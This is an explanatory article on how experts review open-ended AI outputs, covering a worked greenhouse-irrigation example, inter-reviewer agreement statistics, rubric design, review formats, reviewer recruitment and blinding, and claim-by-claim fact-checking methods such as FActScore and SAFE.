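# Expert review of open-ended AI outputs: checking facts, relevance and feasibility, and what it costs

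## What expert review of open-ended text is

In expert review of open-ended text, people with training in a field judge what an AI model has written. They review answers, plans, reports and recommendations, where many different texts could be right, so nobody can write down a single correct one beforehand. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) calls human evaluation the gold standard for complex tasks, but lists cost, time and scale as problems. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that the share using human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 percent. The share using automated graders, which are language models that apply the criteria in a person's place, rose from under 1 percent before 2023 to 46 percent in 2025.

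### One answer with three faults

Suppose a grower has 60 tomato plants in a greenhouse without mains water or electricity. She owns a 1,000-litre tank that stands on the ground, a battery-powered tap timer and a box of drip emitters, small nozzles that each let water out at a fixed rate. The emitters are a model called R2. She asks a language model how to keep the plants watered while she is away for two weeks, and gets this:

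> You can run a drip line from the tank, with one R2 emitter at each plant. The R2 passes 2 litres an hour, so half an hour a day gives each plant 1 litre, and the tank will last 16 days. Tomatoes belong to the nightshade family, like potatoes and peppers. Bush varieties stop at a set height, while vining varieties keep growing. Once you have screwed the timer and the line to the tap at the foot of the tank and opened the tap, you can leave.

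The figure of 2 litres is wrong. According to the manufacturer's data sheet (invented, like the rest of the case), an R2 passes 4 litres an hour, so the plants would use 120 litres a day and the tank would run dry on the ninth day. The reviewer can find this error only by checking the data sheet, because the answer's arithmetic is correct if the 2 is accepted.

Everything in the paragraph on nightshades is true, so fact-checking would not catch its only fault, its irrelevance to the grower's question.

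The answer's last paragraph, on the tap, is relevant and contains only instructions, so there is no statement to look up. But a metre of water puts only about a tenth of a bar of pressure on the tap, and the R2 stays shut below half a bar, so no water comes out. An irrigation fitter would probably foresee this. The grower would find out before she left only if she thought to open the tap. A reviewer who checked only facts would change one digit and pass the answer, and the plants would die.

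### Terms

An output is open-ended when many different texts could be right, so it can't be graded against a single answer key. Yang and colleagues use a similar definition. They include tasks whose results people judge on language and meaning, and exclude classification and anything a computer can verify by running it or by looking for one exact result. The greenhouse answer is open-ended even though parts of it are clearly right or wrong.

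Comparing open-ended text with an answer key is unreliable because a good answer can look nothing like the key and a bad one can nearly match it. "Ask a neighbour to come by every other day with a watering can" would save the tomatoes, but it shares hardly a word with a model answer about drip lines. If the key is a corrected version of the drip-line answer, a copy with the 4 changed back to the incorrect 2 differs from it by only one character. Exact matching scores both answers zero. Scores that count shared words, such as BLEU and ROUGE, do worse because they rank the incorrect copy far above the neighbour answer. Szymanski and colleagues find that such scores often miss what depends on context. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of expert-level tasks, treats both exact matching and ROUGE as increasingly obsolete for long professional outputs.

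Reviewers can mark an answer by token, span or claim. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes text. A span is an unbroken run of tokens, such as "passes 2 litres an hour". A claim is a single statement that a reviewer can check on its own. The choice of unit changes the count of errors. In the greenhouse answer, one wrong token in the first paragraph makes three claims false: the emitter's flow, the daily litre for each plant and the 16 days. A reviewer who marks spans might report one error where a reviewer who checks claims reports three.

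A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, that reviewers use to score an output. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) ask that the criteria be explicit and independent of each other, that the relation between them be stated, and that different people checking the same criterion get the same result. A rubric for the grower's request might give three points for the correct flow of the R2, three for a way to get enough pressure at the emitters and one for staying on topic. Real rubrics are longer; *Xpertbench* has 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints for each task.

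An expert reviewer is someone who judges outputs in a field they have trained in, unlike a crowd worker hired for general tasks. The amount of training required varies by project. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on work from 44 occupations, required task writers to have at least four years of experience in the occupation and to complete an interview, a background check, some training and a quiz. These writers averaged 14 years of experience. Other professionals from the same occupations then compared finished work without knowing who or what had made it, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

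Who counts as an expert also depends on the question. The irrigation fitter is the better judge of the tap, but the grower knows best whether she had any use for the nightshades. Szymanski and colleagues found a similar division when they asked people to write criteria for answers on nutrition and mathematics teaching. The experts wrote criteria about facts and preventing misconceptions, while the lay users cared more about presentation and ease of use.

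### Is it true, does it serve the task, would it work

Reviewers need different evidence to check an output's facts, its relevance and its feasibility. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran a human evaluation, has an entry for whether evaluators judge the output on its own, against the input, or against something outside the system.

Reviewers need an external source to check whether an output is true. The form gives the example of factual accuracy, which evaluators judge against a source of real-world knowledge, in this case the data sheet. They judge whether the output serves the task by comparing it with the request, using what they know about what people usually mean by such a request.

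Feasibility means whether the plan would work if somebody carried it out as described with the means available. It fits the form less well. One of the listed kinds of outside evidence, the performance of a larger system that uses the output, comes close. But often there is no source to check a plan against, so somebody has to try it. Until then, the reviewer's verdict is a forecast, which can be good or bad.

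The three questions don't cover qualities that evaluators judge from the output alone, such as fluency. These qualities matter less than they used to. Yang and colleagues found that the share of dialogue-system papers asking human evaluators to judge fluency has fallen sharply, which they attribute to models now routinely writing fluently.

In real reviews, too, an answer can do well on one question and badly on another. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the reasons experts gave for preferring a professional's work to a model's. Grok 4, a model from 2025, was one of the two with the fewest accuracy errors, but the most common reason it lost was that it had not followed the instructions. An average over the three questions can therefore mislead. With its figure corrected and its middle paragraph cut, the greenhouse answer would be true and relevant, but it still would not get anything watered.

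### Agreement between reviewers

A single reviewer can make mistakes or misinterpret the criteria. Review organizers therefore give at least some items to two or more reviewers and measure raw agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers gave the same verdict.

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), explain why percent agreement is hard to compare between studies. Some agreement happens by chance, and how much depends on the number of labels and how common each one is. Two people who label at random will agree half the time if there are two equally likely labels, and a third of the time if there are three. Chance agreement is much higher when one label is far more common than the others. If one of two labels applies to 95 percent of items, and two people assign labels at random in that proportion, they will agree on 90.5 percent of items,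 so an observed agreement of 90 percent would be worse than chance.

Reviews of fairly good answers produce lopsided labels, because most claims in a fairly good answer are correct. Take two reviewers who check the same 100 claims. Each calls 90 of them correct, and they give the same verdict on 84. Those totals fix the whole table:

| | B: correct | B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
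| **A: false** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Had both labelled at random while keeping to their own 90 and 10, they would both have said "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the claims and both "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. So chance alone gives 82 percent. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

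kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each reviewer had called half of the claims false, they would have agreed on 50 percent by chance, and the same 84 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

For comparison, the experts in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. If we treat their task as a choice between two pieces of work and ignore ties, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and their agreement corrected for chance is about 0.42. That is well above 0.11, even though their raw agreement of 71 percent is lower than 84 percent.

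In the table, at least one reviewer flagged 18 claims as false, and both flagged 2 of them. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) recommends a measure called specific agreement for such cases, which is twice the number of items both reviewers flagged, divided by the total number of flags they raised. For "false" it is 4 / 20, or 20 percent, and for "correct" the same calculation gives 91 percent. The figure for "false" is the relevant one when the purpose of a review is to find errors.

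Some researchers treat a low kappa on lopsided data as an artefact. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms in social media comments, reports kappas of 0.000 despite high raw agreement in subsets where one annotator had given every item the same label. For example, if one reviewer calls all 100 claims correct and the other calls 90 correct, they agree on 90 percent, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90 percent, so kappa is zero. The study relies instead on raw agreement and on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. For the table above, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent, and the coefficient is 0.80.

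So the same 100 claims yield 0.11 or 0.80, depending on the coefficient, and both figures are calculated correctly. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that kappa behaves like a measure of reliability in the strict sense, the ability to tell items apart. A fact-checker needs that ability to separate false claims from correct ones. A reviewer who flags nothing has given no evidence of it, so a kappa of zero seems fair. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures wherever one label dominates. Printing the four cells of the table would be better, because readers could then calculate whichever figure they trust.

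Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction for chance to any number of reviewers, even when some have not judged every item (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). On an ordered scale, it can also count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. In Krippendorff's example, four observers' ratings of 12 items give an alpha of 0.743 when treated as unordered categories and 0.815 when treated as ranks.

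All of these numbers come from samples, often small ones. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians each class 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Kappa is 0.45, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67, which is consistent with anything from rather poor to quite good agreement.

### Why agreement does not show that reviewers are right

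Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, distinguishes reliability, the consistency of an instrument, from validity, its correctness against some standard. In his example, a mercury thermometer that varies by 0.1 degrees is more reliable than an infrared one that varies by 0.4. But if the mercury thermometer's scale is printed five degrees too high, it will give nearly the same wrong reading every time.

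Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Two of them might wrongly guess from the name R2 that the emitter passes 2 litres an hour, and both mark the claim correct. A third reviewer who made the same guess would only make the result look more reliable. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers may share a prejudice "while still being objectively wrong". James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that reviewers can also make the same mistakes because of oversimplified guidelines, similar backgrounds that leave them with the same blind spots, or deadlines so tight that everyone takes the same shortcut.

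Four of the five obstetricians call between 6 and 9 of the 20 traces abnormal, and the fifth calls 12 abnormal. Leaving her out raises average agreement between pairs from 73 to 88 percent. Higher agreement alone doesn't justify excluding her, because we can't tell from these figures whether she is too quick to see trouble or the other four are too slow. Deciding that requires evidence from outside the panel, such as how the babies fared.

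Disagreement is easier to interpret, at least on questions of fact. If two reviewers differ over the flow of an R2, one of them is wrong, and checking the data sheet will settle which. Reviewers who differ over whether a line on tomato varieties helps the grower may simply have read her request differently, and James warns against treating low agreement of that kind as a sign of poor work. He advises researchers to publish comparisons with outside references alongside their agreement figures. In the worked case, someone would start by drawing a random sample of the 82 claims that both reviewers passed and looking up the sources. Any error the reviewers share is among those claims, and no coefficient computed from their verdicts will reveal it.

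## Choosing criteria, formats and reviewers

### From a vague aim to usable criteria

Reviews often begin with an aim that everyone accepts but people would apply differently. OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users, and *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) quotes a guide that asks for a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. A rater can't tell from that phrase how warm a reply about tax should be. But before rating anything, the contractors summarize what they believe the user wants. When two ratings differ, these summaries can show whether the raters understood the request differently or judged the reply differently.

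In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty with a checklist for AI companies' test reports. They replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how a test was developed, with concrete ones, such as whether it states the question writers' experience in the field. Five people then tried a draft on two real reports, and the team reworded it based on their feedback.

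For open-ended answers, organizers can write a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) has one for each of its 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security. One researcher drafted the factual criteria and made each worth one to five points. A second expert in the topic then reviewed the draft with the first, often changing it extensively. The team also compared rubrics for similar questions so that the same advice about the same type of scam would earn the same credit.

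Some of the criteria are negative, meaning that an answer earns points by leaving out a misleading or harmful statement. The rubric for a question on Tor, a network that hides what its users do online, has 13 points for facts to include and 8 for errors to avoid. A blank answer would therefore earn 8 of those 21 points, or 38 percent.

Organizers can find a rubric's faults quickly by trying it on an answer its author did not expect. The rubric suggested earlier for the greenhouse gave six of its seven points for the flow of the R2 and the pressure at the emitters. The answer that tells the grower to ask a neighbour with a watering can would get only the remaining point, for staying on topic, although it would save the plants. A second reviewer might give it more, reasoning that an answer without emitters can't get their pressure wrong. The reviewers differ because the rubric's author was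 thinking of drip lines. "Every plant would get enough water for the two weeks" and "any figure for the R2 is correct" are better criteria, and both reviewers would probably pass the watering-can answer on each.

Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, did this on a larger scale for health care. They drew criteria from 69 publications and had 23 experts comment on them over three rounds, until nobody had a substantive objection. Fifteen clinicians then tried the rubric on 250 outputs, and their feedback shaped the final version. Pairs of clinicians chose the same point on the four-point scales only 31 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the scenario. When the researchers merged each scale into "agree" and "disagree", the figures rose to between 59 and 80 percent. Part of that rise is automatic, since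 chance agreement is higher with two options than with four. The pilot was needed to show how differently reviewers would apply a rubric that the experts had found sensible.

Pilot agreement is worth calculating separately for each criterion, because an average can hide which definition needs work. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts rated 60 items and reached a kappa of 0.80 on how well the replies soothed the user, but only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64) on a criterion called Endorse.

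### Five ways to record a verdict

The same reviewer will report different things about the greenhouse answer depending on the form she has to fill in.

| Format | What it reveals | What it hides | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans | The exact words at fault, such as "2 litres" | Omissions, such as any advice to test the line before leaving | Correcting a text, or teaching a model where it went wrong |
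| A verdict on each claim | Three false claims: the flow, the daily litres and the 16 days | The padding, which is true, and the instructions, which claim nothing | Texts full of facts that have sources |
| Rubric points | Which requirements the answer meets | Anything the rubric's author did not foresee | Many answers to one question, when somebody needs the reasons |
| A score from 1 to 10 | How good the reviewer thinks the answer is | The reasons, and whether another reviewer's 6 means the same | Quick screening, or a quality that comes in degrees |
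| Better of two | Which answer the reviewer would rather have | Whether either works: a copy with the correct flow beats the original, and the plants die under both | Ranking models or versions |

Reviewers spend much of their time reading, whatever the format. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing the better of two long responses took 419 seconds. Marking the good and bad spans as well brought the total to 455 seconds, only 9 percent longer, and yielded nearly five disliked spans per response. Rating on a scale takes about as long as choosing. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports 53 seconds per item on a five-point scale and 45 seconds for a simple choice between two, though with only five people in each group.

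Judging claims takes longer when each one needs a search. The experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) limited the work by picking five to eight central claims from each research report and checking whether the citations supported them. They took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three such reports by overall preference.

Some large tests use rubrics and others use comparisons, and their organizers rarely explain why. GDPval's experts picked the better of two pieces of work, while physicians wrote rubrics for HealthBench, a test of health answers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats directly. A model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers judged them. The lawyers alternated from task to task between scoring each answer on a ready-made rubric and choosing the better answer in each pair.

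When reviewers chose between two answers, they favoured the higher-quality one 67 percent of the time. Their rubric scores favoured it 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The gap widened when the researchers pooled all the judgments on a task. On average, the ranking from choices correlated at 0.91 with the intended ranking, and the ranking from rubrics at 0.15. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, while a rubric score took 4.7 minutes.

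These particular rubrics did poorly, but the result is weaker evidence about rubrics in general, because the researchers varied qualities such as depth, nuance and willingness to take a position, which a list of required contents can easily miss. About three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties.

Length also complicates the result, since the better answers were usually longer. The researchers reversed the difference in length in 300 pairs, had lawyers judge them, and estimated that about 66 percent of the preference advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share held for the whole data set, the figure for the choices would fall to about 56 percent, barely above that for the rubrics. This is the pessimistic reading, because a longer legal answer may be better if it covers more.

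Comparing every pair of answers saves time only when there are few answers. Three answers make three pairs, but six make 15 and ten make 45. At the median times above, comparing every pair takes about as long as scoring every answer when there are six, and nearly twice as long when there are ten. An organizer can compare only some of the pairs, but the results will be less precise.

A review can combine formats. The reviewers in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) chose the better of two reports and gave their main reason in one to three sentences. In *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, two evaluators applied a rubric, and the researchers also had every verifiable number checked against the original publication. The second combination would suit the greenhouse plan, with a rubric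 for whether the plan works and stays on topic, and claim verdicts for the figures.

### Finding and training reviewers

An expert's training has to cover the question being reviewed. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* used six family physicians with 10 to 16 years of practice in Kenya. They rated 11 things, including whether advice took account of local culture and resources. A doctor from elsewhere might know the guidelines but not what a Kenyan clinic has in stock. Yang, Chen and colleagues let their lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise.

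Organizers usually check qualifications on paper. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) read the CVs of biologists they recruited for *ABC-Bench*, though to take the test rather than to grade it. They required a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, a year of molecular biology or cloning, and two years of Python programming. But a CV can't show whether somebody notices errors. Organizers can test this cheaply by giving candidates a few answers with known faults, such as the greenhouse answer, and seeing who spots the problem with the tap.

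Reviewers should also have little stake in the result. All 15 clinicians in the OMNI pilot were investigators on the study. The first three reviewers in *RubRIX* (2026), a study of AI replies to people who care for relatives, were co-authors checking their own automated grader. They ended up agreeing with it in 89 percent of cases. Two outside researchers later agreed with it in 88 percent, which is some reassurance that the co-authors' figure was not inflated.

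Training can be short. The annotators in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets* had a two-hour session and 100 practice items with feedback. The Kenyan physicians went through the rubric and then discussed unclear ratings together before the main scoring. Experts may still disagree after training. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management, and their kappas were still between 0.45 and 0.64 after several rounds of calibration. A trainer could probably raise agreement by teaching everyone to follow one person's opinions, but the reviewers would then share that person's mistakes. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, calibration for the report comparisons was meant to align how reviewers read the criteria, but not their preferences.

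### Blinding, shuffling and overlap

Reviewers who know which model wrote an answer may judge the model's reputation instead of the answer, or protect somebody's interests. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) had reason to worry about this in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, because the company behind the study was comparing its own medical models with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They hid the source of each answer from the doctors and randomized the order of the cases. Blinding could not fully remove the conflict of interest, since the same team chose the tasks and criteria. Blinding also fails when the text reveals which model wrote it. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that some outputs may contain the model's name, which an organizer can delete beforehand.

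Shuffling the answers keeps order effects from helping or hurting one model in particular. A mediocre answer looks good after three bad ones, and reviewers are tired by the time they reach the last answers. In side-by-side comparisons, organizers should also shuffle which answer appears on the left.

Having several reviewers judge each item reduces the influence of any one of them, but it is expensive. For preferences between audio clips, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that moderate reliability took three to four raters per clip, and that good reliability would cost nine times as much as single ratings. Many organizers therefore have only part of the material judged twice. Kocaman and colleagues set aside 100 of their 500 cases for this, drawn at random within each type of task and specialty. Drawing at random avoids understating agreement by picking only difficult cases,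 or overstating it by picking only easy ones.

### Settling disputes

Averaging works well when reviewers' errors are random. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* were right only two times in three on single comparisons, yet their pooled choices came close to the intended ranking. Averaging works badly when one reviewer knows something the others don't. Suppose two gardeners give the greenhouse answer 8 out of 10, and the irrigation fitter gives it 1. The mean is 5.7, which matches no reviewer's opinion, and the answer would pass a majority vote.

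Discussion would let the fitter explain about the pressure, but it can also let the most confident person win. Reviewers should therefore write down their verdicts before they talk, and organizers should keep those first verdicts. *RubRIX* used this order, with its co-authors as reviewers. They judged 50 responses each alone and agreed with the automated grader in 137 of 150 cases. After they went through all 150 together, they agreed with it in 133. Because the first verdicts were kept, we know that the discussion changed at least four of them.

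An average of experts' scores is also easier to agree with than any one expert's scores, because it contains less of each expert's individual variation. In *What Users Cannot See*, two automated graders reached kappas of at least 0.63 with the mean of the two experts on every criterion, including the one on which the experts reached only 0.40 with each other. The paper warns against concluding that the graders did better than the experts.

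### What the STREAM standard asks about graders

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and outsiders often learn little about the testing methods. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and drew up STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose about such tests. Four of its 28 criteria concern human grading.

| Subject | Minimum | For full credit, also |
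|---|---|---|
| Rubric or answer key | Its origin, with the authors' qualifications and affiliation if it is new | Any quality control, and the treatment of ambiguous questions |
| Graders | Their qualifications and institutional affiliation | How many there were, how the organizers recruited them, and any training |
| Process | The content of the instructions, and whether grading was blind | The number of independent graders per item, and the method for resolving disagreements |
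| Agreement | Whether it was high | A statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, or, if none is suitable, a description of the disagreements |

Readers need to know the graders' qualifications to judge whether they were suited to a technical subject. They need to know how many graders there were because a few graders' errors and biases can sway a score, and how they were recruited because the method can skew the panel. McCaslin and colleagues ask how disputes were resolved because a majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent, and a single arbiter can have too much influence. They want agreement between graders reported because disagreement may point to unclear instructions, badly designed questions or real uncertainty in the field.

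They also provide sample texts for companies to follow. In one, three graders score answers blind and in random order, spending eight minutes on each question. Their scores differ on 23 percent of questions. They discuss each of these for 15 minutes and drop it if they can't reach consensus, which removes 7 percent of responses. That last figure is useful to readers because the dropped responses are probably among the hardest to judge, and a score that excludes them may not hold for such cases.

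The standard covers only reporting, so a company could use two poorly qualified graders who knew which answers came from its own model and still earn full credit by disclosing this. The criteria also don't require companies to report the minutes per question, although McCaslin and colleagues include that figure in their sample text and warn that graders with too little time may give superficial grades. The criteria on human graders don't require a company to say whether the graders used AI.

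### How reviews go wrong

Time logs show when reviewers rush. Someone who spends two minutes on a 1,500-word answer has probably not read all of it. Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest that their lawyers' quick choices may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer. Very long times are less informative. One evaluation in their data took 3,244 minutes, more than two days, presumably because someone had left a browser open.

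Paying a fixed amount per task can encourage people to rush. Liu and colleagues paid their biologists $200 per task, with a limit of five hours, so someone who used all the time would earn $40 an hour and someone who finished in one hour would earn $200. The biologists apparently did not rush, since they spent 175 hours on about 35 submissions, close to the limit on average. A reviewer who is paid per verdict and has no test to pass may be more likely to rush.

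A reviewer's standards can drift over weeks of work, so that after fifty bad answers a mediocre one starts to seem good. Organizers can catch this by mixing already-scored items back in. The annotators in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets* judged 10 percent of their items again after a week, and Kocaman and colleagues also repeated judgments after a break. If most second scores are higher, the standard has moved, whereas changes in both directions mean that the reviewer was unsure the first time.

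Secret use of AI is harder to detect. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that contractors who work on improving OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do it. For the report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which puts the workforce on some projects at more than ten thousand. One contractor said that many people had been caught. Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026) summarizes a New Scientist investigation that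 found the same practice among many AI trainers.

OpenAI's projects use a second layer of contractors to check the first layer's work. To spot AI use, these reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. They must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. They must not tell suspected contractors which signs they noticed, because that would make AI use easier to hide. The reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation.

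Signs like these mostly catch people who paste in a chatbot's prose. If a reviewer asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, waits a few minutes and clicks its choice, there is no prose to inspect. Liu and colleagues also used software that took screenshots while their test-takers worked, and compared the submissions with answers from AI models. Requiring a written reason for each choice would also help, though a chatbot can write that too.

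Reviewers who secretly use AI can make a review look better than it is. Two reviewers who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, whatever their own expertise. If an organizer then uses their verdicts to test an automated grader built on a similar model, the grader will probably pass, because the verdicts reflect a model much like its own.

Some reviewers don't try at all. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or purposely picked the worst one. Such a person should stand out on pairs where one answer is plainly better and everyone else agrees. Organizers can also estimate the damage by recalculating the result without each reviewer in turn. When Yang, Chen and colleagues did this with their 51 lawyers, the share of choices favouring the better answer stayed between 66.1 and 67.5 percent. Organizers can learn little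 about individual answers from this check, though, and they can't correct a random verdict by comparing it with others if only one person judged the answer.

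## Checking an answer claim by claim

If a reviewer checks a long answer one claim at a time, a second reviewer can see which claims she rejected and look them up. The result is usually a percentage, which depends a good deal on how she divides the text into claims.

### The steps, worked on four sentences

Suppose the grower asks a model whether R2 emitters would suit her tank, and gets this:

> The R2 is a black plastic drip emitter with a removable cap. It passes 4 litres an hour and lasts about ten seasons. It opens at a tenth of a bar, so it will run from your tank. It is a pleasure to use.

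A reviewer with the manufacturer's data sheet would proceed as follows.

1. Split the text into claims. The flow and the lifespan share a sentence, but one could be true and the other false, so they become two claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. "It will run from your tank" becomes "The R2 will run from a 1,000-litre tank that stands on the ground". Without the last part, a reviewer might picture a tank on a six-metre tower, which would give enough pressure, and pass the claim.
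3. Drop what nobody can check, here the pleasure of using an R2. The instructions in *TriQua* (2026) keep an opinion if the text reports that somebody holds it, so "Growers call it a pleasure to use" would stay in, as a claim about growers.
4. Search for evidence. The data sheet is enough for most of these claims, but the one about the tank also takes a calculation.
5. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. *DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written research reports, has a separate label for sources that the checker could not open, because a paywall or a broken link tells us nothing about the claim.
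6. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims checked.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The R2 is made of black plastic | Data sheet: black plastic | Supported |
| The R2 has a removable cap | Data sheet: removable cap | Supported |
| The R2 passes 4 litres an hour | Data sheet: 4 litres an hour | Supported |
| The R2 lasts about ten seasons | No lifespan on the data sheet | Not found |
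| The R2 opens at a tenth of a bar | Data sheet: half a bar | Contradicted |
| The R2 will run from a 1,000-litre tank that stands on the ground | Half a bar takes about five metres of water | Contradicted |

Three of the six claims are supported, so the score is 50 percent.

Another reviewer might treat each sentence as one claim and reject any sentence with an unsupported part. She would pass only the first of the three sentences, a score of 33 percent. A third might split the answer more finely, counting as separate claims that the R2 is a drip emitter, is plastic, is black, has a cap, and that the cap comes off. With the claim about flow, that makes six supported claims out of nine, or 67 percent. All three reviewers read the data sheet correctly and differ only in how they count claims.

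Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags. It can be split into one claim for each state, or further, into claims such as "California exists". Two scores are therefore comparable only if the same splitting method produced both.

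### FActScore and SAFE

Much of today's claim checking is based on the procedure in FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), although the scores they report are for models that few people still use.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for short biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. Human annotators then corrected the splits, dividing facts further in 18 percent of cases and merging them in 34 percent. A second group, freelancers who had listed fact-checking as their expertise and passed a two-hour test, compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant.

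The score of an answer *y* is

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C]

where A is the list of atomic facts in the answer, C is the chosen source, and the bracket counts 1 for each fact *a* that the source supports and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the answers it gave, leaving out refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent.

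These scores include irrelevant facts in the denominator. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Based on the paper's label counts, it would have scored about 85 percent if irrelevant facts were excluded.

Min and colleagues had two people label a tenth of the material. The two labelers agreed on 96 percent of the facts from InstructGPT, 90 percent from ChatGPT and 88 percent from PerplexityAI. About 70 percent of the disagreements came from facts that were open to debate. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but according to its text, Alexander Graham Bell made a metal detector decades before Fischer patented his.

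The labelling cost $4 per biography, or roughly 12 cents a fact, with 26 to 41 facts in each. Scoring 6,500 more biographies this way would have cost $26,000, so Min and colleagues built an automated version. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores, partly because facts wrongly marked as supported offset facts wrongly marked as unsupported. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a smaller model did, but most of its errors were marking unsupported facts as supported, and its overall scores were further from the human ones for two of the three systems.

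Google DeepMind's SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses a language model to both search for evidence and judge the facts. It splits an answer into individual facts, rewrites each one to stand alone, searches Google and rates the fact based on the results. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72 percent of roughly 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76.

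If those 100 are typical, the human raters were wrong about at least 21 percent of all the facts and SAFE about at least 7 percent. The true figures could be higher, because these exclude any mistakes that both made. The paper called such performance superhuman. Gary Marcus, a researcher who often criticizes claims about AI, replied that this may only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". The comparison doesn't show how SAFE would do against specialists.

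SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as human raters, or about 20 cents an answer at the $4 rate that Min and colleagues paid. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) paid 49 cents an answer when they ran SAFE for *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Each answer took 29 minutes when the program checked facts one at a time.

### What specialists add

For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 484 people with formal training and at least three years of experience in one of 32 fields. They wrote questions from their own work and then judged AI answers to them. For each claim, they recorded whether it was correct, whether it mattered to the question, whether the cited evidence supported it and whether they would trust the source. They then corrected the answer.

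Any careful reader can compare a claim with a web page, but the specialists could also judge the page itself. For about 51 percent of the medical claims, they did not rate the source as reliable. One answer about breast cancer relied on a blog comment. Specialists also supply background knowledge missing from the source. One answer recommended calcium carbonate for raising the pH of water, but its source described this effect only for alkalis in general. An automated checker rejected the source, while the expert accepted it, presumably knowing that calcium carbonate is an alkali.

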